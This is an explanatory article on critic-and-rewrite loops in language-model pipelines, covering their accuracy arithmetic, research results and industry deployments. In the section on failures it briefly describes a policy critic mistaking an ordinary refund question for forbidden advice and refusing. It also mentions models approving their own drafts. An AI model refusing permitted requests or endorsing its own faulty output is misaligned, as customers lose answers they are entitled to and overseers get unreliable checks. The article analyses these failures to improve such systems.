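# Failure modes of critic-and-rewrite loops in deployed language model pipelines

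## The parts of a critic-and-rewrite loop

In a critic-and-rewrite loop, one call to a language model writes a text, another judges it, and another revises it in response, all before a user or the next program receives the result. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it receives, and a call is one request to it with its reply. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, classes this kind of repair as post-hoc correction, as opposed to correction during training or while the model is still writing. Post-hoc correction needs no access to the model's internals, so a company can use it with a model it only rents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the loop the evaluator-optimizer workflow in *Building effective agents*, while other engineers call it reflection, self-refinement or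 generator-critic.

For example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant whether the shop accepts returns of opened headphones. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches for relevant text before writing an answer. It retrieves two passages from the help pages. One allows returns of unopened items within 30 days for a full refund. The other allows returns of opened headphones within 14 days for store credit, and the shop asks for the order number. The generator then writes a draft telling the customer that they can return the headphones within 30 days for a full refund and should have the order number ready.

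The critic, a second model call, receives the question, the passages and the draft, and reports that the 30 days and the refund apply only to unopened items. The rewriter changes that sentence to 14 days and store credit and leaves the order number unchanged. This critique and rewrite make up one round. The critic then reads the new version and finds nothing wrong. The gate, a rule in ordinary code, releases the answer.

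### The algorithm

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, set the loop out as four steps: generate, feedback, refine and stop. With the shop's passages added as source material, it looks like this:

```
draft = generate(request, sources)
for round in 0, 1, 2, ...:
    critique = feedback(request, sources, draft)
    if stop(critique, round):
        break
    draft = refine(request, sources, draft, critique, history)
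return draft
```

In the original method, Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), a single model drafts, critiques and rewrites under three different prompts. The rewrite step receives all the drafts and critiques so far, to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the critique contains an agreed signal such as a high enough score. The paper's experiments allowed at most four rounds and showed large gains on some tasks and almost none in mathematics.

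The last line returns the current draft whatever the reason for stopping. That is fine if the critic had no more complaints, but if the rounds ran out, the loop returns a draft that the critic has just faulted. Such a draft only loses a point on a benchmark, but in the shop a customer reads it. A deployed loop therefore needs a gate as well as a stop rule. When the answer is still bad, the gate can block it, pass the conversation to a person, or release it anyway.

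The gate need not depend on the critic's judgement either. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that builds tests for companies' question-answering systems, an LLM writes a critique that is used only as instructions for the rewrite, and a validator in ordinary code decides whether the output passes. This works where code can recognise a good output, such as a file in the right format, but nobody has a validator of this kind that can check whether an answer reflects a company's returns policy.

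### The choices a builder makes

Should the critic be the same model as the generator? Self-Refine used one model throughout. The designers of *WinSyn* gave the critic its own prompt and, where possible, its own call, to lower the risk of a model endorsing its own output. There is some evidence for going further and using another model altogether. The team behind *chATLAS* (2026), a documentation assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, tried a layer in which a model judged each answer and ordered a new one if the quality fell below a threshold. It worked best with a judge different from the generator, and then corrected over 15% of the answers that had been wrong. (The team did not deploy it, because of the added delay and complexity.)

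The critic's input matters as much as the choice of critic. A critic that received only the customer's question and the draft could judge that the answer sounds plausible, but it would have nothing to check the 30 days against.

Critiques also differ in form. Microsoft sells a service that checks a text against its sources, and its documentation, *Groundedness detection*, describes two modes: a fast one that returns only a yes or no, and a slower one that explains what it flagged. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications. A yes or no is enough for a gate, but it gives a rewriter very little to work with. Madaan and colleagues prompted their critic to name the faulty phrase and propose a concrete change. On one task, reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT's score fell from 43.2 to 31.2 when the feedback was generic instead.

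The rewriter may replace the whole text or edit only the flagged part. Microsoft's service has an optional correction step, still in preview, that edits only the flagged part. The Decoder reported that a smaller model checks each poorly supported sentence against the source document, and that the step can drop a sentence with no support and rewrites one with partial support. Even a local edit can lose information. In one of Microsoft's own examples, a support bot gives the interest rate as 5%, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction fixes the figure but omits the date, even though the customer had asked for the current rate.

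The last part is the number of rounds. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) reports that production systems use one or two critique passes, and treats the source of the feedback and the stopping condition as the decisive choices. It separates loops that stop when a model judges the output good enough from loops that stop when an outside check, such as a test suite, passes. The shop's loop is the first kind, and most of the trouble with such loops comes from relying on the model's judgment to stop.

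### Relatives of the loop

A filter judges a draft but does not rewrite it. Intercom describes one in *The Fin AI Engine™* for its customer-service agent, Fin. The filter checks whether a drafted answer addresses the question and rests on the company's own support content. If a check fails, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and brings in a human. Such a filter can withhold a good answer but, unlike a rewriter, cannot turn it into a bad one.

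An offline judge scores answers after the customer has received them, for the people who run the system. A wrong score distorts a quality report but doesn't change the customer's answer. LLM-as-judge is the general term for using a model instead of a person to assess text, and it covers both offline judges and critics. Much of what researchers know about critics comes from studies of judges.

A system can also write several drafts and choose one instead of repairing a single draft. Anthropic describes a voting version in which the same task runs several times and a program combines the results. The system doesn't rewrite any draft, so a correct one stays correct, though the system may not choose it.

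The method most similar to a critic-and-rewrite loop is correction inside a single chain of reasoning, where a prompt tells the model to pause and check itself as it writes. *ReFlect* (2026) tested this with a Qwen and a Llama model. Over 90% of the checking passages were stock phrases saying that all was on track, and checking changed the answer in 1 of 60 runs with Qwen and in none of 60 with Llama. The paper attributes this to the design, in which the model reasons and checks in the same stream of text and no separate program decides when to intervene. The evidence is limited, and a separate critic call can produce stock phrases too, but it leaves a draft and a verdict that a program can store, compare and count.

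### Where such loops run

The ride-hailing company Lyft translates the text of its app and website with a critic-and-rewrite loop. sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling Localization with AI at Lyft* (2026) summarises a February 2026 post by Lyft's engineers describing the design. A fast model, the Drafter, writes three candidate translations of each English string. A slower reasoning model, the Evaluator, grades each one "pass" or "revise" for accuracy, fluency, fit with Lyft's brand terms and technical correctness. If any candidate passes, the Evaluator picks the best. It writes critiques only if all three fail, and the Drafter then tries again, up to three attempts in all.

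Lyft's engineers gave several reasons for separating the roles: errors are easier to spot than to avoid, a model that grades its own work tends to approve it, and each role can use a suitably priced model. They offered these as common sense, without a test of one model doing both jobs. According to InfoQ's *Lyft Scales Global Localization Using AI and Human-in-the-Loop Review* (2026), the pipeline handles about 99% of user-facing content, and Lyft aims to finish 95% of translations within 30 minutes. Lyft can publish the machine's version immediately, then replace it with the text linguists approve after review. Live chat between riders and drivers takes a separate, faster path.

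DoorDash, the delivery company, runs something close to the shop example. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers couriers' questions from help articles. A lightweight program first measures how closely the answer resembles the articles. If the resemblance is too weak, an LLM evaluator receives the answer, the articles and the conversation, and checks whether the answer is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. Only an answer that passes reaches the courier. If an answer fails, the system may try again or hand over to a human agent. DoorDash credits the guardrail with cutting hallucinations (statements that the sources do not support) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. These are the company's own figures, and they do not separate blocked answers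 from those repaired by a retry.

Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant that writes long reports, combines the critic and the rewriter in one call. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), by gauravanand of Microsoft, describes a feature named Critique in which one model searches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft against a rubric and writes the improved report. Microsoft currently uses a GPT model for the draft and a Claude model for the review and rewrite, and offers the feature only in its early-access program.

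*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding assistants, found only one, Aider, whose main loop is a critic-and-rewrite loop. Aider's critic is largely ordinary software, since the loop feeds errors from tests and code checkers back to the model.

### Misses, false alarms, precision and recall

A critic's errors are either misses or false alarms. A miss is a real fault that the critic does not report, as when it overlooks the 30-day refund. A false alarm is a complaint about acceptable text, such as an objection to the order number, which the passage does ask for. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that are justified. Recall is the share of the real faults that it catches.

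In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a small Gemini model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. The same Gemini model and gpt-oss-20b, which comes from a different model family, then each judged all 100 drafts as critics, without the answer key.

| | Same model as critic | Different model as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 41 | 27 |
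| Wrong drafts accepted (misses) | 7 | 21 |
| Correct drafts rejected (false alarms) | 18 | 1 |
| Correct drafts accepted | 34 | 51 |
| Precision | 41 of 59 (69%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Recall | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |

The model that judged its own work caught more errors, largely because it rejected more drafts overall, both correct and wrong. Rejecting a wrong draft counted as a catch even if the critique named the wrong fault. The pipeline treated the other model's empty or unreadable reviews, 16% of its total, as acceptances, so some of its 21 misses may be formatting failures.

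Precision also depends on how many drafts contain errors. If the critic's rates stay the same, a larger share of its complaints are false when the generator makes fewer errors. Nearly half of these drafts were wrong. If only 5 in 100 of the shop's drafts contained an error and both critics kept the same rates, the self-reviewing model would catch about 4 errors and raise about 33 false alarms per 100 drafts, a precision of roughly 11%. The other model would catch about 3 errors and raise about 2 false alarms, a precision of about 60%, although that figure is based on a single observed false alarm.

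### What deployment changes

Tanveer could fill in the table because the problems had known answers. A live system has no answer key. The shop would see only that one critic rejected 59 drafts and the other 28, and could not tell from those numbers which it should prefer. Often there is no single right answer to look up, either. Girme, Miller and colleagues, in *Eval-driven development*, write from experience at Airbnb that correctness is subjective for such systems, so that an AI often has to evaluate an AI, with failure modes of its own. The remedy is to have people label a sample of real traffic. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a production system whose operators repeatedly audited the judge in this way. On one agent, 66.7% of the tasks that the judge marked as completed really were, and it recognised 53.8% of the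 completed ones. (Here "positive" means a finished task, not a fault, so the figures do not compare with Tanveer's.)

Users are also waiting, which limits how many calls a loop can make, and often nobody reads the output before it goes out. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents still relied on people to check outputs, while 52% used an LLM as judge. Every team in its case studies that used a judge paired it with human review. Experts reviewed the cases where the judge had low confidence, and people looked at only a random sample of the rest. A wrong answer that the judge rates with high confidence will therefore usually reach the user unread.

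### Where each failure starts

Some failures begin before the loop starts. If the help page on headphones is out of date, the generator can repeat it faithfully, the critic can confirm that the passage supports the draft, and the customer still gets a wrong answer.

The critic can miss errors or raise false alarms. It will miss the 30-day error if it never receives the passage on opened headphones, misreads that passage the same way the generator did, or favours text that resembles its own. A critic that enforces a policy might mistake an ordinary question about refunds for a forbidden request for financial advice, so the customer gets a polite refusal.

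The rewriter can ignore a sound critique or obey an unsound one. It can also make an unrequested change, such as turning "store credit" into "a refund" while correcting the 14 days. The stop rule can cause harm by allowing an unnecessary round, in which a correct answer is judged again. The gate can cause harm by releasing the draft regardless when the rounds run out. No single part causes the delay and cost. Each call needs the output of the one before it, so the calls run in sequence, and the customer waits for all of them even when the first draft was right.

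## When a round of critique helps and when it hurts

A round of critique can change accuracy only by fixing wrong drafts or making correct ones wrong. Most of the dispute over whether language models can correct themselves comes from counting the fixes and overlooking the correct drafts that became wrong.

### The arithmetic of one round

Suppose 50 of the shop's 100 drafts are right, and the loop has a keep rate of 0.95 and a fix rate of 0.30. After one round, 47.5 of the 50 right drafts are still right and 15 of the 50 wrong ones have become right, so accuracy rises to 62.5%. For any starting point:

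new accuracy = old accuracy × keep rate + (1 − old accuracy) × fix rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this equation and introduced the split between keeping and fixing. They call the keep rate the confidence level and the fix rate the critique score. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside help, but the equation holds for any loop because it depends only on whether drafts were right before and after the round.

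If the same loop is given a better generator, one that is right 90 times in 100, the round keeps 85.5 of the 90 right drafts and repairs 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. Accuracy falls because the critic and rewriter, though no worse than before, have more right drafts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

The round gains (1 − old accuracy) × fix rate and loses old accuracy × (1 − keep rate). Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for the old accuracy gives the point at which the round makes no difference:

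break-even accuracy = fix rate / (fix rate + 1 − keep rate)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. A round of critique helps a generator below that level and harms one above it. If the two rates stay constant, repeated rounds move every generator toward 86%, whatever its starting accuracy, because each round multiplies the gap to 86% by the keep rate minus the fix rate, here 0.65. Over three rounds, the weaker generator rises from 50% to 62.5%, 70.6% and 75.9%, while the stronger one falls from 90% to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9%.

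A loop tuned on a weak generator can harm a strong one. A team might measure a gain of 12.5 points, deploy the loop, switch to a better model a year later and lose accuracy without changing the critic. If the generator is 90% accurate and the loop fixes 30% of wrong answers, it must keep more than 96.7% of right answers correct to raise overall accuracy. At 99% generator accuracy, that threshold rises to 99.7%.

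In practice, the rates change between models and between rounds. If the new model also serves as critic, it may keep more of its right answers, but the mistakes a better model still makes are likely to be harder to find. Mistakes that survive a first round are also likely to be harder to find.

In a loop that rewrites only rejected drafts, the fix rate cannot exceed the critic's recall, and the keep rate cannot fall below the share of correct drafts that the critic accepts. In Tanveer's experiment, a Gemini model reviewing its own olympiad answers rejected 18 of 52 correct drafts, so its keep rate could have been as low as 65% if the rewriter had made all 18 wrong.

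### Rates from real models

Yang and colleagues measured both rates for eleven models. The table shows the results, in percent, for four of them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula for each model's rates.

| Model | Before | Keep rate | Fix rate | After | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 84 |
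| DeepSeek-67B | 82.4 | 99.1 | 3.7 | 82.3 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 92.1 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 95.9 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama3-8B did, but still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. Qwen2.5-72B corrected very few of its wrong answers but gained slightly because it changed almost none of its right answers to wrong ones. These models are now outdated, but the pattern follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on their age.

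With Llama3-8B, prompts that led the model to keep more of its right answers mostly led it to fix fewer of its wrong ones, and vice versa. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the question again, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt that stressed confidence raised the first rate to 96.2% but lowered the second to 14.6%. A prompt that told the model to look for errors lowered the first to 67.8% and raised the second to 48.7%, which is a worse result for any generator that is usually right. Examples in the prompt produced the same trade-off. Only further training improved both rates. The team trained models on questions paired with right and wrong first answers, so that the models practised keeping the right ones.

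### What Self-Refine measured

The enthusiasm for these loops owes a great deal to Self-Refine, whose algorithm the previous section set out. Madaan and colleagues tested it on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. These are the results with GPT-4:

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Preferred outputs | 25.4 | 74.6 |
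| Sentiment reversal | Preferred outputs | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Preferred outputs | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables, judged by GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Required concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Several of the largest gains are gains in preference scores. People compared the two outputs blind, and GPT-4 served as a stand-in for them, with reported agreement of 68% to 82% depending on the task. The two dialogue scores add up to 100, as shares of a head-to-head vote would, so a rise from 25.4 to 74.6 means that the judges preferred the refined reply about three times in four. It doesn't mean that the loop repaired faults in half of the first replies, and neither a keep rate nor a fix rate can be calculated from it.

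The gain almost disappears in mathematics, where problems have right answers. The paper attributes this to the critic. ChatGPT's feedback said everything looked good in 94% of cases, but ChatGPT had solved only 74.8% of the problems on the first attempt. Even if it had criticized only wrong answers, it would have missed about three quarters of them. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

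The first round usually raised scores the most. Averaged over three models, the score for code optimisation rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds. Constrained generation, in which the model must fit up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Those gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points roughly halve each time, much as they would if the rates were constant from round to round. Sentiment reversal rose by about a point a round, from 33.9 to 36.8.

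To test whether the loop helps only by giving the model more attempts, the team had ChatGPT write four independent outputs without feedback and asked people to compare the refined output with all four. People still preferred the refined one, which is good evidence that the feedback itself helps, at least for tasks judged by taste. For maths problems, however, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a majority vote over independent answers beat a debate between model copies with the same number of responses.

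Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successes and 35 failures from code optimisation and mathematics. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the rewriter misapplied good feedback in only 6%. That 6% is about two cases, so the exact share means little, but the critic clearly caused most of the failures. In 33% of the successes, the rewrite was correct even though the feedback was partly wrong. By contrast, Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often failed to produce feedback in the required format, and when the team supplied correct feedback, it still often repeated its old output or invented a conversation.

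### The value of knowing which answers are wrong

Huang and colleagues noticed that several earlier successes had relied on the answer key. The loop in those studies checked each answer against the key and stopped if it was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. This fixed the keep rate in the formula at 100%. To measure the key's effect, the team ran the same loop with and without it, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

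| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

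GPT-4 initially answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. With an answer key, the loop reopened only the 9 wrong answers and corrected 4, raising the total to 195. Without the key, two rounds of critique lowered the total to 178, so at least 13 right answers became wrong. The model could correct nearly half of its mistakes when the key identified them, but it could not reliably tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

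Most of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonSenseQA with the answer key could have come from elimination, with very little reasoning about what was wrong. Each question has five options, and learning that an answer is wrong removes one of them. Guessing at random among the remaining options, with two tries, would correct half of the mistakes, and GPT-3.5 corrected 57%.

To explain why GPT-3.5 collapsed on the same benchmark without the answer key, Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

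*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed self-correction research up to May 2024 and found no reliable demonstration that a prompted model can improve its answers on general tasks using its own feedback. Models could refine an answer when given good feedback, but producing that feedback was the bottleneck. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running the code, or after training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

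The survey allows an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. Asked to name politicians born in New York, a model may struggle to produce a clean list but can check each name separately. Likewise, anyone can see whether a sentence contains five required words. Kamoi and colleagues think that many real tasks lack this property, and they object to the common assumption that recognising an error is always easier than avoiding it. (Lyft's engineers gave that assumption as one of their reasons for a separate critic.)

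They also object that a loop looks good if its first draft is needlessly bad, so a fair test should start from the best draft the generator can write with the information available to the loop. By this standard, some of Self-Refine's tests were unfair, because the prompts for the first draft contained poor instructions or examples with wrong labels, while the correction prompts described the task properly. Huang and colleagues had earlier rerun Self-Refine's constrained-generation task with its original prompts, and the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then wrote a first prompt that included the instructions originally given only in the feedback step. A single call with this prompt scored 81.8, and adding the correction loop reduced the score to 75.1.

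If the critic enforces a rule that is missing from the generator's prompt, adding the rule to that prompt is a simpler fix than adding a critic. A critic is worth adding only for the faults that remain after that.

### The reply: neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed the losses to how Huang and colleagues had worded their prompts. A prompt that tells the model to find problems implies that there are some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 is asked where you would find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers that it would be in a field. When told to find problems, it says that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify whether the response is the most appropriate answer, it keeps its original answer.

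The team compared three sets of correction prompts on six benchmarks. Before correction, GPT-4 averaged 89.09% and Llama 3.1 averaged 73.79%. The prompts with "find problems" lowered these averages to 80.52% and 62.10%. Prompts that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect lowered them less, to 86.66% and 71.78%. Prompts that avoided all such words raised them slightly, to 89.65% and 74.76%.

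They also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word every time. Higher temperatures make that choice more random. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, so one randomly chosen word could reverse the verdict, and its ability to correct itself fell as the temperature rose. GPT-4 gave its reasons first, and the temperature made little difference.

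The two papers have similar data despite their opposite titles. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy, so chance cannot fully explain the loss. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a much smaller loss than with their default prompt. With neutral wording, Liu and colleagues found an average gain of about one point or less. Neutral wording seems mainly to stop the loop from spoiling right answers, and it gives the critic no new way to find wrong ones.

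### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of revision on 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about cause and correlation).

One of the BoolQ cases is very close to the worked example. Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of the questions correctly, which was above its break-even point of about 87%. After critique, it kept 94.6% of its correct answers and fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones. It corrected 122 mistakes but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 88.2%.

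The gains in the study are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, with 381 answers repaired and 44 spoiled. But Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same benchmark, and 91.9% for a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 21.7% in Zhang's panel. The study's setup evidently kept first answers far below what such models can do, possibly because of short output limits and strict answer formats. Much of the improvement may therefore come from repairing avoidable errors, as Kamoi and colleagues warned.

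Zhang also tested a gate, a small classifier that uses signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to select which answers to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every case that the gate was fitted and tested on separate data. A gate of this kind also needs labelled examples from the task.

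*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the shop's task because its answers have to respect documents. It contains 1,008 questions that require a written answer from the financial reports of two companies, with evidence and calculations. A GPT-4o judge gave each answer between 3 and 15 points. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers using its own feedback, its score fell from 9.8 to 9.2, and its numerical accuracy also fell. A finance-trained critic of the same size raised the score to 10.0. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 7.5 to 6.7 with its own feedback and rose to 8.0 with a 70B critic. Larger models' scores barely changed, with GPT-4o going from 13.7 to 13.5.

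The Python code that each model wrote for its calculations did improve. The loop ran this code and returned the results, including any error messages. The share of code that ran successfully rose from 26.3% to 29.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.1% to 27.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. So within a single loop, each model improved where the loop returned its errors but not where it had to find them itself.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and argue that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They report how many of all the answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The rates below convert those figures into the percentage of initially right answers that stayed right (keep) and the percentage of initially wrong answers that were corrected (fix). The logic task (SAT) asks for true-or-false values that satisfy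 a long formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, both appear here in multiple-choice form.

| Model and task | Before | Keep rate | Fix rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6 | 100 | 74 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 62 | 20 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 23 | 12 | 13.5 |
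| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0 | 97 | 25 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 73 | 16 | 35.4 |

Haiku never changed a right answer to a wrong one in the logic task, where it could check its solution against the formula. On BBEH it lost more than a third of its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam its accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though it abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers, because it had so few to begin with. That gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of correction.

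The Gemini models show how critique affects a strong generator. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview kept 97% of its right answers and gained about one point, which was not statistically significant. Its break-even accuracy there was about 88%, only four points above its starting accuracy. Stronger models are now in use, and a loop that revises their drafts has to preserve an even larger share of the right answers.

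Stav and colleagues found one failure that a live system could detect without an answer key. In Codenames, a word game where the model gives a clue for several target words, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A rewriter that changes nearly everything cannot be reacting to particular faults. The paper suggests treating an unusually high rate of changes as a warning.

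Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, do some of their correction before the draft exists. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had a model write the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution, had another model corrupt a number or an operation, and let the first model continue as if the text were its own. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 96.4% on GSM8K normally and 89.3% with the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Gemma 2 27B from 90.8% to 12.1%. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its natural ones.

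If R1 has already corrected most of its mistakes while reasoning, a separate critic receives drafts with fewer errors, and probably harder ones. Both changes make an extra round of critique more likely to lower accuracy, but direct evidence is mixed. In Zhang's study, a 14B model trained on R1's outputs gained 6.5 points on GSM8K from an extra round. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 wrong answers corrected and 31 right ones spoiled, but about half of its first attempts had hit the length limit before the reasoning was finished.

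### Loops that check proofs

Mathematical proof is the best counterexample to the pessimism of 2023. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The team wrote prompts for drafting, verifying and refining fully rigorous proofs, and did not retrain the models. Six problems make a small test, but they were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

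*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) shows the effect of the rounds more directly. The model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. DeepSeek ran 32 independent attempts at each problem from a list of olympiad candidates. The share of sound proofs rose substantially with the number of revisions allowed, and the proofs the model rated highest were much better than the average attempt. This suggests that its self-assessment tracked proof quality rather than just rising with every round. The measurements depend on DeepSeek's own verifier, which judged each proof 32 times and took the majority verdict. Some of the gain may also come from extra room to work, since the hardest proofs often did not fit into a single attempt.

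These critics have an advantage over the critic of a commonsense question, mainly because the evidence is in front of them. A proof has to justify every step on the page, so a critic can test one line at a time and point to the line that fails. A bare answer such as "tropical forest" has no steps to test, so the critic can only rely on the same memory that produced it. Olympiad problems also suit a loop because first attempts often fail, so there are many wrong answers to fix and few correct ones that a rewrite could spoil.

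A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step mechanically. Kamoi and colleagues cite Baldur, a 2023 system that used a proof assistant in this way to improve its proofs. Once the checker accepts a proof, the loop can stop, which holds the keep rate at 100% because no later round can spoil the proof. The checker plays the role of the answer key in Huang's experiment, but it is available to a deployed system. It does not verify that the formal statement is the theorem someone meant to prove.

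The shop's critic falls between these cases. It can check the claim about 30 days against the passage on opened headphones almost as directly as it could check a line of a proof, but no program can verify the whole answer, and most drafts are already correct. If 95 of 100 drafts are correct and the loop repairs three quarters of the other five, it gains just under four correct answers. For a net improvement, it must leave more than 96% of the correct drafts correct.

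## What the critic is shown

The shop's critic caught the 30-day error because it received the passage on opened headphones. If the pipeline had sent it only the customer's question and the draft, its input would have been the same whether the shop takes back opened headphones for 30 days or for 14, so its verdict could not have depended on which rule is true. A more capable model would have the same problem. It could fall back on its training, but that covers shops in general, not this shop's policy.

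*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case from RAGTruth, a collection of answers by retrieval systems in which people marked the errors. A user asked what a second-floor addition to a house costs on average. The system found three passages but replied that they gave no basis for a figure. A judge that received only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong, since a careful system should admit ignorance when information is missing. When the researchers added the passages, the judge flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

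*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how well a critic detects faults when it sees only the final reply and when it sees every step. In a simulated support desk, a script handles each request correctly, and a program then inserts a single fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14B model that saw only the request and the reply could not detect these four kinds. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. A team that tests its critic only on faulty drafts could easily mistake indiscriminate flagging for detection.

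### A better model does not replace the source

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI vendor Hosho, ran judges on several public datasets and changed only whether the judge received the source material. One dataset, LLM-AggreFact, pairs claims with documents and records whether people found each claim supported. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they left alone, so guessing gives 50%. On 1,100 claims, three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Without the document, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only about one point higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it costs 10 to 17 times as much, while adding the document raised Gemini's score by 22 points. Newer models may have learned more public facts, but not a company's unpublished rules.

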